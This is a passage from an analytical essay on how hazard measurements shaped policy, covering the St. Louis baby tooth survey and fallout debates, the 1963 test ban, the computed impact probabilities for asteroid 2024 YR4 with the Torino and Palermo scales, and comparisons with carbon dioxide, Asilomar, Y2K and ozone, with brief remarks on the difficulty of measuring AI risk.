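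By the end of the 1950s much of the data was public. Anyone could buy the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Contamination from Weapon Tests* (1958) for $3.50 and look up strontium-90 levels in air, water, food and human bone. The US Public Health Service published *Radiological Health Data* every month. The Federal Radiation Council, a government advisory body, tabulated the radioactivity of pasteurised milk. It also listed measured levels of caesium-137, another fallout product, beside the predicted ones, so readers could check its forecasts.

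Officials also had a set level at which to act. In 1961 the president accepted exposure guidelines from the council, and Utah took protective measures under them when fallout rose there in 1962. The Federation of American Scientists reported that a citizens' group in St. Louis then published a more detailed account of events in Salt Lake City, and called for countermeasures to be ready before the next peak.

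In December 1958 that group, the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, began collecting baby teeth as a way to study bone without needing bodies. A baby tooth takes in strontium-90 mostly while it forms, before birth and in infancy, so each tooth is a dated sample of one child's early exposure. Children shed these teeth from about the age of six. The survey's booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, urged families to send teeth at once because the ones children were then losing could never be replaced.

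The physician Louise Reiss ran the collection, with help from schools, churches, dentists and scout groups. According to Washington University, whose dental school did the laboratory work, almost 15,000 teeth were collected in the first year. The Public Health Service paid for the laboratory, which did not open until 1961. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, its staff crushed the teeth and measured them with a Geiger counter, shielded by two 250-pound steel plates cut from the hull of a First World War battleship. The steel was made before nuclear testing, so it contained no fallout.

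Reiss published the first results in *Science* in 1961 as *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, which covers 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. The central finding was that teeth and bones growing under the same conditions take up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so researchers could measure teeth instead of bones.

Later results showed that children born in St. Louis in 1964 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their baby teeth as those born in 1950, according to Medical Xpress (2009). Washington University gives a hundredfold rise for births between 1945 and 1965. The figures need not conflict, because levels were close to zero at the start and the ratio therefore depends heavily on the baseline year. The levels also rose and fell with the bomb tests.

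Researchers repeated the survey in New York, the Gulf Coast states, Canada and Germany. *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth* (Froidevaux and Haldimann, 2008) compared plutonium in Swiss baby teeth with earlier strontium-90 results. *Radioactivity and radionuclides in deciduous teeth* examined Japanese baby teeth formed before the Fukushima accident, and the highest reading was 2.05 millibecquerels per gram of calcium, or less than 6% of one strontium unit.

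Outsiders could check results from some kinds of sample more easily than others. Anyone with a radiochemistry laboratory could buy a litre of milk and test it. Testing human bone required access to the dead, which in practice meant help from hospitals or governments. Collecting children's teeth required only the trust of parents, which a citizens' group may well have won more easily than the AEC would have.

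These outside counts mattered because the AEC had a reason to make fallout look harmless, since an alarming result could end its tests. (AI laboratories that test their own models have a similar conflict of interest.) But the public argument was seldom about whether the AEC had falsified its counts, and the St. Louis booklet itself cited the AEC's finding that strontium-90 in soil and food was rising every year. The AEC's main advantage was that it could choose what to measure, when to publish and how to describe the risk. It kept Project Sunshine secret for about three years.

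Withholding a high radiation reading was less useful once others were measuring fallout too. The UN scientists could draw on measurements from Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and Mexico as well as American ones. A federal agency funded the St. Louis laboratory, so it was less independent than its reputation suggests, but that agency did not test bombs.

### Proportional harm or a safe dose

By the late 1950s scientists knew fairly well how much strontium-90 was in milk and bone, but not how much disease it would cause, because the evidence on radiation and leukaemia came from far higher doses. The British researchers W. M. Court Brown and Richard Doll had studied patients who received X-ray treatment for a disease of the spine. Of those whose bone marrow had received 2,750 roentgens or more, 0.176% developed leukaemia. For X-rays, a roentgen is roughly equal to a rem, the unit used in the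 UN working paper. The paper estimates the lifetime marrow dose from one year of testing at 5.4 to 12 millirem (thousandths of a rem) for people who get their calcium from milk, and 32 to 73 millirem for people who live on rice. The patients in the 2,750-roentgen group had received more than 37,000 times the highest of these doses.

Scientists had two main ways to bridge that gap. One was to assume that harm is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, so that a thousandth of the dose causes a thousandth of the cases. The other was to assume a threshold, a dose below which radiation causes no leukaemia at all. Under the proportional assumption the calculation is simple:

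cases = K × P × D

P is the number of people, D is the average dose, and K is the number of cases per person per unit of dose. For a world population of 3 billion, the UN group's figures give about 68 leukaemia cases per millirem. At that rate, one year of testing would eventually cause between 365 and 820 cases if everyone lived on milk, or between 2,190 and 4,920 if everyone lived on rice. Natural radiation would cause 6,800 cases a year on the same assumption. If there is a threshold dose, fallout would cause leukaemia only in people whose total dose from all sources exceeded it, and the number of cases could be zero.

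The scientists warned that their results were only numbers that existing knowledge could not rule out, not likely outcomes. The calculation for leukaemia had 16 steps, from the amount of strontium-90 entering the stratosphere to the dose in the marrow, and several were assumptions. For inherited defects, the estimate of K alone (the number of cases per million people per rem) ranged from 43 to 1,710, a factor of 40.

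Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who campaigned against the tests, argued that harm was proportional to dose and that every test would therefore cause illness or death in some people. Libby, by then an AEC commissioner, accepted that there might be some risk but considered it tiny compared with the risks people take every day. His argument didn't depend on there being a safe dose, though one would have strengthened it.

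Libby and Pauling could have used the same estimate. If a year of testing caused 820 cases of leukaemia, that would be one person in 3.7 million, and about an eighth of the number due to natural radiation. Libby could stress the small risk to any individual, while Pauling could stress that 820 people would become ill. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957) tried to reconcile the camps by arguing that statements about the size of the hazard could seem to conflict and still be legitimate. The proportional view was not confined to the AEC's critics. Jones's *A Summary and Evaluation of the Problem with Reference to Humans* (1957), a report printed for the AEC, treated radiation sickness as having a threshold but other kinds of harm as proportional to dose.

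More counting would not have settled the matter, because leukaemia takes years to appear and a case caused by fallout looks like any other. The St. Louis survey could not help either, because it did not follow the children's health, according to the UNC School of Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*. The total dose to the world's population from testing was about 50 times that from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, but it was spread so thinly that researchers have had to look for its effects in national statistics on childhood leukaemia and infant deaths. UNSCEAR (1994) still reported that population studies could not detect statistically significant effects at low doses. AI danger is even harder to measure, because it has no established dose-response relation even for high doses.

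The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955, with scientists from 15 countries, to assess the evidence that governments were arguing over. In its first report, published in August 1958, the committee concluded that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic harm and perhaps direct harm to those exposed. It did not decide whether harm was proportional to dose or began only above a threshold. It said that its estimates might be too low or too high, and that a slow rise in radiation might do appreciable damage before anyone could identify the cause.

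The committee also wrote that steps to reduce exposure, including an end to contamination by nuclear explosions, "will act to the benefit of human health", but it left the decision to governments. The New Zealand Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* describes two votes that show how political the wording was. Members rejected a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate end to testing by ten votes to three, with two abstentions. They split five to five, with five abstentions, on an Indian proposal to name the tests as the main source of rising contamination worldwide, although that was a question of fact.

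The committee's second report, published in September 1962, covered strontium-90 in human bone, caesium-137 in food and people, and carbon-14 from the tests, according to the review *The Effects of Ionising Radiations on Human Populations*. The committee still could not give a firm dose-response relation for low doses. It judged it prudent to assume that any dose might do some genetic damage, and this time it stated outright that a final end to nuclear tests would benefit present and future generations.

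### The counts and the 1963 treaty

On 5 August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) repeats a popular claim that the baby teeth persuaded President Kennedy to sign. John Gilster, one of the survey's scientists, said more carefully that "we were given credit for stopping nuclear testing". Alvarez and Mangano (2022) say the survey played an important role in the treaty's ratification. *UNSCEAR*, an article from the International Atomic Energy Agency, credits the committee's two reports with laying the scientific grounds for the treaty. Mangano's research group now owns the survey's unused teeth, so he has an interest in its reputation, and the agency belongs to the same UN system as UNSCEAR.

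The famous fifty-fold increase cannot have influenced anyone at the time of the 1963 treaty, because a child born that year would not have started losing teeth until about 1969. The survey then had teeth only from children born up to about 1957. Opposition to testing also began before the survey. The National Academies describe it as a significant political force by the mid-1950s, and the United States and the Soviet Union began a pause in testing of almost three years in the autumn of 1958, before the St. Louis laboratory opened.

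The claim that the tooth results contributed to the treaty's ratification is better supported. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts that Eric Reiss, a physician and Louise Reiss's husband, presented the results to the US Senate when he testified for the treaty. It is unknown how many votes he changed, if any.

There is firmer evidence that officials worried about the politics of fallout science. In May 1958 Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the United Nations, read a draft of UNSCEAR's first report and sent Washington a secret warning, now in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*. He noted that the risk from tests was statistically only a fraction of that from natural and medical radiation, but he expected the public to oppose any danger from tests "no matter how small". He listed seven examples of material that might alarm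 the public, including an estimate that continued testing could, on the worst assumptions, cause 2,000 to 30,000 leukaemia cases a year, along with bone tumours and genetic defects. He advised Washington to announce any move towards a suspension of tests before the report came out. Lodge thus expected the report to increase the pressure for a suspension even though its numbers were so uncertain.

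Governments also had military reasons to limit or continue testing. In 1958 the White House asked its science advisers to study what the United States would lose if tests were suspended, what the Soviet Union would lose, and whether anyone could monitor a ban. The President's Science Advisory Committee (1958) lists these three tasks in its covering memorandum and does not include fallout among them.

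There are two good explanations for why the treaty left underground tests legal. They release little fallout, which the ban was meant to reduce, and they were the hardest tests to police. According to the United Nations record, a speaker in a 1962 debate cited an estimate that, without on-site inspections, the signals from about a hundred earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union would be indistinguishable from those of nuclear explosions. The Soviet government replied that existing instruments could identify all explosions from far away and that no international control system was necessary. The two sides could agree to ban the tests that each could detect for itself. Concern about fallout made a partial ban worth having, but radiation counts were not the only reason for the agreement. As Alvarez and Mangano acknowledge, the treaty did not slow the nuclear build-up.

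Government intelligence services checked compliance with the test ban treaty by detecting explosions, and the National Security Archive has documented this monitoring. Strontium-90 in milk would have been a poor test of compliance because it arrived late and did not identify the country responsible. Strontium-90 fallout in the northern hemisphere peaked in the year the treaty was signed, and nearly all of it came from bombs exploded before the signing.

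## Asteroid orbits and computed impact probabilities

Ozone and fallout readings measure something already in the air, soil or body, whereas an asteroid warning is about a collision that has not happened and probably never will. Astronomers use an asteroid's measured positions and the laws of motion to compute its impact probability, which is the chance that it will hit a planet or moon on a given date. The positions are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

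The best-documented case is 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. On 18 February 2025, NASA put its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 at 3.1%. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), that was the highest probability the agency had recorded for an object of this size or larger. Within a week, the estimate had fallen to 0.004%.

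### From telescope images to a probability

An asteroid appears in a telescope image as a dot or short streak among the stars. Astronomers measure its position in arcseconds (1/3,600 of a degree) relative to nearby stars whose positions are precisely catalogued. The ATLAS survey telescope in Chile made the first four measurements of 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, with errors of about 0.2 arcseconds (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4 during a Torino scale level 3 alert*). Observers send the measured positions to the Minor Planet Center, a clearing house in Massachusetts.

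The next step is to fit an orbit. Six numbers define one, for example the asteroid's position and velocity in three dimensions at a single moment. A computer starts with a trial orbit, calculates where the asteroid should have appeared at the time of each observation, and adjusts the six numbers until the total mismatch is as small as possible:

χ² = Σ (observed position − calculated position)² / σ²

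Here σ is the expected error of each measurement, so a position with half the expected error gets four times the weight. *Reweighting the Observations* (Vavilov, Liu and Hestroffer, 2025) stresses that the orbit's reliability depends strongly on these weights. About a fifth of the data on 2024 YR4 arrived in an old format that could not include error estimates, and analysts gave some of those positions less weight or left them out.

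Many slightly different orbits fit the observations of an asteroid almost equally well. The simplest way to compute an impact probability is to sample thousands of these orbits, choosing better-fitting ones more often. Each orbit is then run forward under the gravity of the Sun, Moon and planets, and the probability is the share that hit the Earth. In the B612 Foundation's *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk*, 150 of 10,000 sampled orbits hit, a probability of 1.5%. The foundation used open-source software and invites readers to run it themselves. NASA's system, Sentry, uses a method that needs less computing.

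### Why the probability rises first

Astronomers usually know the plane of an asteroid's orbit more precisely than the asteroid's position along the orbit, so its possible positions at a close approach form a long, thin line. Suppose the line is a million kilometres long, the positions are spread evenly along it, and the Earth, which is about 12,700 km across, lies somewhere on it. Ignoring the Earth's gravity, the chance of a hit is 12,700 / 1,000,000, or 1.3%. New observations then shorten the line to 400,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance is now 3.2%, although the asteroid has not changed course. After a few more observations, the line will most likely no longer reach the Earth, and the chance will drop to zero. If the asteroid is going to hit, the line will keep shrinking around the Earth and the chance will climb towards 100%.

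An impact probability measures what astronomers do not yet know about an asteroid's path. *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous Since Tracking Began* (Felton, 2025) quotes Richard Binzel, who invented the Torino scale for rating asteroid threats, as saying that "Nature already has settled the question." The probability can rise even if the asteroid was never going to hit Earth.

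Analysts can also estimate how an asteroid's computed impact probability will change as new observations come in. They take each orbit that fits the existing observations, simulate what telescopes would record if that orbit were the true one, and recompute the probability. In January 2025 Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) found a 70% chance that the impact probability for 2024 YR4 would rise above 1%. His slides of 4 February (Farnocchia, 2025, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*) show that it would probably end below 0.1% but could, in the worst case, exceed 20% before the asteroid faded from view.

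### The Torino and Palermo scales

Binzel and his colleagues at MIT created the Torino scale in 1999 to inform the public. Adler (2005) explains in *Impact risk scale revised* that the scale combines the probability and energy of an impact into a whole number from 0 (virtually no risk) to 10 (a certain "global climatic catastrophe"). Level 3, which 2024 YR4 reached, means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localised destruction. According to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025), about 60 other objects had reached level 1, and further observations brought all of them back to zero.

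Whole numbers exaggerate small differences. In December 2024 the first probabilities that three separate centres computed for 2024 YR4 were within 20% of each other, yet two centres rated it 1 and NASA rated it 0. The Torino scale also takes no account of time: an impact in 90 days scores the same as one in 90 years. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, raised both problems and proposed a continuous scale for specialists, now called the Palermo scale:

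PS = log₁₀ [P / (f × T)], where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the possible impact, and E is the impact's energy in megatons of TNT. The background rate f is the average number of impacts a year with at least that much energy, so f × T is roughly the chance of an impact at least that powerful before that date. A value of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as this background, −2 means a hundredth as threatening, and +1 means ten times as threatening.

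For 2024 YR4 at its peak, the impact probability P was 0.031 and the time to the possible impact T was 7.84 years. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), NASA's review of the case, gives a January size estimate of about 56 metres and an impact speed of 17 km per second. At the density that Chesley and colleagues chose as standard, 2.6 grams per cubic centimetre, a sphere of that size has a mass of about 240 million kg and, from ½mv², an energy of about 8 megatons. The background rate is then 0.03 / 8^0.8 = 0.0057 impacts a year, or one in 176 years, which gives 0.045 over 7.84 years. Dividing 0.031 by 0.045 gives about 0.7, whose logarithm is about −0.2. By this formula, the most worrying asteroid in twenty years was slightly less of a threat than the unknown asteroids that might arrive before it.

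That conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem, because astronomers at the time knew only that the asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres wide. Impact energy grows with the cube of the width, so the energy could have been anywhere from 3 to 34 megatons, and the Palermo value anywhere from −0.5 to +0.3.

The formula's background rate is a bigger problem. Farnocchia puts the average interval between impacts of this size at about 5,000 years, which makes them about 28 times rarer than in the formula. With his figure, the Palermo value at the peak would be +1.3, or twenty times the background. Chesley and colleagues fitted their curve to older estimates based largely on counts of lunar craters. Keeping the formula fixed makes ratings comparable from year to year, and a different rate would not reorder asteroids of similar size. But the claim that 2024 YR4 was below the background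 is unreliable.

Farnocchia's interval also allows a rough check on the probabilities. If they are accurate, about one in a hundred asteroids given a 1% chance of impact will hit. If asteroids of this size hit about every 5,000 years, astronomers should find one with a 1% chance about every 50 years. They have found one in the quarter of a century since they began rating asteroids, which is consistent with that rate, though a single case proves little.

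### 2024 YR4, from discovery to all-clear

ATLAS found the asteroid two days after its closest approach. The three centres that compute impact probabilities (NASA's, ESA's and Italy's NEODyS) soon put the chance of an impact in 2032 at about 0.05%. Most such probabilities fall as observations come in, but this one kept rising. Wildfires forced JPL to close in January, but Farnocchia kept working from his home in Idaho, and the two European centres were unaffected.

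On 27 January 2025 the impact probabilities computed by all three centres passed 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observers and modellers set up on a United Nations recommendation, issued its first warning outside an exercise. The UN's space office sent the warning to member states on 30 January.

By then the asteroid was so faint that only larger telescopes could observe it, and from 9 to 15 February the light of the full Moon stopped observations. On 18 February NASA added two new positions, and its estimate peaked at 3.1%. It fell to 1.5% the next day. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* credits observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile with halving ESA's own estimate. The probability fell below 1% on 20 February, and on 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) closed the alert at 0.004%, or one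 in 26,000. On 8 March the centres formally excluded an Earth impact in 2032, according to *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025).

The alarm might have lasted much longer if the asteroid had been smaller. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) considers an asteroid about 10 metres wide on the same orbit. Telescopes on the ground would have lost it in early February, while the chance of an impact was above 1%. Although the physics would have been just as good, astronomers could not have ruled out the collision without more data.

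### The Moon

The observations that ruled out an impact with Earth did not rule out one with the Moon. NASA put the probability of a lunar impact at 3.8% in the spring of 2025, and raised it to 4.3% after the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) measured the asteroid's position once more in May. In *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta from a 2032 Lunar Impact*, Wiegert and colleagues (2025) ran their own simulation and got 4.1 ± 0.2%, with 410 simulated asteroids striking the Moon. The margin matches the sampling error, since the square root of 410 is about 20, which is 0.2% of the 10,000 orbits that their percentage implies.

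De Wit and colleagues give the numbers needed to work out the probability of a lunar impact by hand. They give the asteroid's position in 2032 as a distance along a line through the Earth's centre, at right angles to the asteroid's approach. The predicted position from the 2025 orbit was −269,000 km, with a standard error of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if its true position were between −260,500 and −257,870 km. Those limits are 0.37 and 0.48 standard errors from the prediction, and about 4.2% of a bell curve lies between them.

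JWST observed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was far too faint for ground-based telescopes. Three groups within the team measured the images separately and agreed to within about 0.05 arcseconds. The new prediction was −280,610 km with a standard error of 720 km, so the nearest position that would result in an impact was 28 standard errors away. IAWN's *2024 YR4* records that the chance of a lunar impact dropped to zero on 5 March 2026. The asteroid should pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, and the new orbit rules out a collision with Earth for the next hundred years.

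JWST found the asteroid only half a standard error from the position predicted from its 2025 orbit. This is better evidence for the method than the fall of the impact probability to zero, because almost any method looks right when it gives a low probability to something that does not happen.

In *2024 YR4*, independent researchers Deen and Lam (2026) report what they believe are faint traces of the asteroid in archive images from 2016. If they are right, it will pass 22,001 ± 49 km from the Moon's centre, which agrees with the JWST result. They did not use a space telescope, and they wrote when the official chance of a lunar impact was still about 4%. Their detections await confirmation, and according to NASA's review, specialists are wary of such claims because a mistaken identification can skew the whole orbit.

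### Cross-checks and agreed levels

Astronomers learned from some embarrassing alarms to check their results before announcing them. In March 1998 the Minor Planet Center announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid more than a kilometre wide, would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and might hit it. Astronomers at JPL ruled out a collision within about a day, and astronomers then drew up procedures for reviewing such results before publication. In December 2004 the chance that the asteroid Apophis would strike in 2029 reached 2.7%, and it was rated 4 on the Torino scale, still the highest rating any asteroid has received. Archive images ruled out that impact within days. Four months later astronomers reworded the scale to avoid causing needless fear.

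Today, when a result has a Palermo value above −2, the three centres alert one another and verify it before they post it. By the formula above, 2024 YR4's value was just above −2 when its impact probability was 0.05%. The centres use the same public observations but their own software and their own rules for weighting data. On about 21 January 2025, NASA computed an impact probability of 0.5%, ESA 0.99% and NEODyS 0.89%. The analysts met on the next two days to compare weights, rejected observations and timing errors. At the peak, NASA's estimate was 3.1%, ESA's 2.8% and NEODyS's 2.3%.

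These checks have limits. The analysts agreed in January that small differences were acceptable but that all three centres' estimates should cross 1% at the same time. This avoided a confusing announcement, but it makes their agreement on 27 January weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Comparing answers also can't reveal a faulty position measurement if all three centres use it. To catch such errors, astronomers rely on several telescopes observing in the same period. Japan's space agency and the B612 Foundation ran their own calculations, and Japan's results were similar, though slightly lower.

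There are two agreed thresholds for action. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a warning when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which includes national space agencies, is supposed to start planning possible missions when an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. Asteroid 2024 YR4 met both sets of conditions, but on 5 February the group decided it was too early to recommend missions and chose to wait for the spring's observations. The second threshold is guidance, and neither threshold commits a government to spend money.

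### What AI would need instead

The calculation works because astronomers can use gravity to predict an asteroid's position in 2032 from its position today, and the forces that the simplest model leaves out are small. De Wit and colleagues estimate that the push from unevenly radiated heat would widen the uncertainty for 2024 YR4 by only 5%. An equivalent calculation for AI would need a tested theory that predicts, from measurements of present systems, what later systems will do and what people will do with them. Researchers have trends in test results, but these describe only past results and can change when funding, chips or policy change. Unlike asteroids, developers, attackers and governments may also react to a forecast.

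Observations of an asteroid, and the errors in them, determine how much weight each possible orbit gets. A forecaster could write ten thousand scenarios for AI and calculate the share that end badly, but would have to choose how much weight to give each one, so the result would be another expert opinion, much like the survey answers.

The Palermo scale also needs a background rate, which can be estimated from lunar craters because asteroids have been striking the Moon for billions of years. No AI catastrophe of comparable size has ever happened, so there are no events from which to estimate a rate. Anyone using the rate of another kind of disaster would have to argue that AI resembles it. A similar scale for AI would need both a background rate and a way to compute the probability of a catastrophe before a figure of 1% could mean what it does for IAWN. The capability thresholds that AI developers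 have adopted avoid this problem because they describe what a system can do and don't state a probability of harm.

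## Whether readings led societies to act

Governments had begun to act on ozone depletion and fallout before the most famous readings existed, so these cases support the idea that people deal with a danger once they can measure it less than their reputations suggest. A better test is to look for exceptions, where a clear reading led to little mobilization or where societies mobilized without any reading of harm. Mobilization here means making sacrifices collectively to counter a danger.

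### Carbon dioxide since 1958

In March 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The level was about 315 parts per million. It has risen every year since, and recent annual averages are above 420. Stations elsewhere record the same rise. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, contrasts this long record with the short history of ozone science, in which governments agreed to limit CFCs 13 years after scientists first linked them to ozone loss. For carbon dioxide, governments adopted a framework convention in 1992, set binding targets averaging a 5% cut in Kyoto in 1997, and settled for voluntary national pledges in Paris in 2015. Emissions rose by two-thirds between 1990 and 2020, according to Charles Sabel and David Victor's Boston Review essay *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?*

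The Mauna Loa figure measures the cause of the danger, but the resulting harm is less certain. The eventual warming from carbon dioxide is approximately S × log₂(C / 280), where C is the concentration in parts per million, 280 is its level before industry, and S is the warming that a doubling would cause. Grundmann cites the UN climate panel's estimate that S is probably between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. At 420 parts per million, the formula then gives between 0.9 and 2.6 °C of warming. In 2021 the panel narrowed the likely range for S to between 2.5 and 4 °C, and emissions have kept rising, so uncertainty about the harm was probably not the main obstacle to action. Grundmann puts more weight on cost. Five chemical firms in four countries dominated CFC production, whereas carbon dioxide comes from energy, transport, housing and farming in every country.

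### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of experiment, although nobody had fallen ill and there was nothing to measure. They acknowledged that the risk was potential and that hardly any data on it existed.

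About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. The main argument for caution was a plausible account of how an accident could happen. The scientists also had self-interested reasons to be careful. Lawyers warned them that they could be liable if a laboratory worker became ill, and many expected politicians to impose rules if the profession did not. The participants agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they guessed were riskier. These precautions included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976.

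The pause delayed research by about seven months, and some experiments waited years longer. Laboratories also had to pay for sealed rooms and develop the weakened bacteria. Later in the decade, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The Institutes began to relax the rules in 1979. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole alarm as a mistake. Other critics thought the scientists had been too lenient with themselves, because they had kept the decision largely within their own profession and left biological weapons and ethics off the agenda. Watson's complaint depends on results that nobody had in 1974, though researchers could have done the mouse experiment sooner.

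### The Year 2000 computer fault

Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900. Interest calculations, stock control and medical records could all go wrong at once. Nobody could measure how much harm this would do, and forecasts ranged from a nuisance to the collapse of power grids.

The Y2K fault was easy to demonstrate. An engineer could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, and years before 2000, shops had trouble with credit cards that expired in "00". The deadline was fixed, and managers knew that auditors, regulators and customers' lawyers would ask what they had done. The consultancy Gartner estimated that repairs would cost 300 to 600 billion dollars worldwide, and the US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about 100 billion.

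The date passed with few serious failures. One of the worse ones was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin noted that countries and small firms that had prepared little also had few problems, and concluded that much of the money had been wasted. Defenders answered that those countries relied less on old software and that suppliers had already repaired the products they used. Comparing prepared and unprepared organisations provides the best evidence available, and it suggests overspending, but it cannot show how much because the worst systems belonged mostly to organisations that repaired them.

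The Year 2000 fault is therefore only a partial exception. Nobody had a reading of its harm, but any outsider could repeat a test of its mechanism, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had neither a reading nor a test.

### Public worry about ozone

Opinion polls from the time of the Montreal Protocol give little support to the idea that readings work by frightening the public into pressing governments to act. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* cites a poll of Americans from December 1987 and January 1988, when their government had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it. Ozone loss ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water, and fewer than half of Americans expressed "serious concern" about it. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in March 1988.

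Pielke infers that governments can take significant action on an issue even when it is not a top public priority. He cites a review by Paul Burstein, which covered 36 policies according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, an earlier version of the essay. Congress had acted in the direction of public support on only about half of them, and public opinion had more influence when it opposed a measure than when it favoured one. Pielke also notes that few newspaper stories about ozone appeared between 1977 and 1985, while officials were building the legal framework.

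The poll is good evidence that mass alarm didn't force the treaty through, but weaker evidence that the public didn't matter. The ranking shows only how ozone compared with 27 other worries, and nearly half the country was seriously concerned about it. Pielke's count of newspaper stories also leaves out the two periods when one would expect the most coverage: the spray-can scare of the mid-1970s, when shoppers acted before regulators did, and the years after the discovery of the ozone hole.

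Pielke himself credits technology. DuPont, which had a quarter of the CFC market, identified a replacement for its main product in 1976, patented a way to make it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 further patents around the time of the signing. Substitutes made regulation easier to accept, and the threat of regulation gave firms a reason to develop substitutes, whether or not the public followed the readings from Antarctica.

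### Who carried the evidence

Experts, rather than the public, may have been the main link between science and policy. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits an "epistemic community", a network of people who agree on the facts of a problem and on what to do about it. Its members gathered findings, took them to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. They worked partly by persuading individuals and partly by taking over decision-making channels. Haas considers their influence on the US government and DuPont the most important, because every other government and firm faced a new situation once those two changed course.

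Haas based this on more than 35 interviews and on government and UN files, so he had better access than most. But his network is so broad that the argument risks being circular. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the network's members, lists Molina, Rowland and Farman alongside Benedick, the chief American negotiator. If Benedick belongs to the network, then saying it shaped American policy partly means saying that policymakers made policy. Membership also didn't guarantee influence, since Farman's own government kept resisting strong controls.

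Grundmann offers a commercial explanation for the same events. After the United States banned most CFC sprays, US producers complained that their European rivals had an unfair advantage, which international limits would remove. That would explain why American firms came to support limits from 1986 while European firms, who had the same science, did not. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, Adil Najam of Boston University adds that the market leaders faced growing competition from countries such as Mexico and India, and knew they could switch to substitutes faster than these competitors. These motives are compatible with Haas's account, since a firm still needs someone to convince it that regulation is coming.

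### Starting from thin agreement

Sabel and Victor argue that the negotiators in Montreal agreed on little more than stopping ozone loss and, as a first step, halving the use of the most common ozone-depleting chemicals by 1998. They did not agree on how large the risk was, when substitutes would be ready, or whether half was the right amount. In the interview *Fixing the Climate* (Barbera and Sabel, 2023), Sabel says that experts at the time expected to find working substitutes for only about 50% of the products concerned.

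On this view, the treaty succeeded because of how it operated afterwards. Committees of industry experts, academics and regulators took one use at a time, such as solvents, foams or refrigerants, and judged which alternatives worked. Where none did, they granted exemptions. Asthma inhalers kept their CFC propellant until firms had invented several replacements, when the committees gave notice of a ban. The threat of exclusion from the market backed this cooperation. Sabel recounts that China, which had recently invested in CFC factories, joined because it could not otherwise export refrigerators to rich countries.

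Grundmann disagrees with Sabel and Victor about how hard the problem was. He calls ozone a "tame" problem, meaning that it had an identifiable solution, and says that cheap substitutes were becoming available. Some of the disagreement is about dates and products, since spray cans were easy to change but inhalers were not. Each account also supports a broader argument. Sabel and Victor want climate negotiators to copy Montreal's methods, which is more persuasive if the Montreal negotiations began with much still unknown, while Grundmann wants people to stop "learning from Montreal". But the chronology supports Sabel and Victor on the science, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had established what caused the ozone hole.

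### Salient, credible and legitimate

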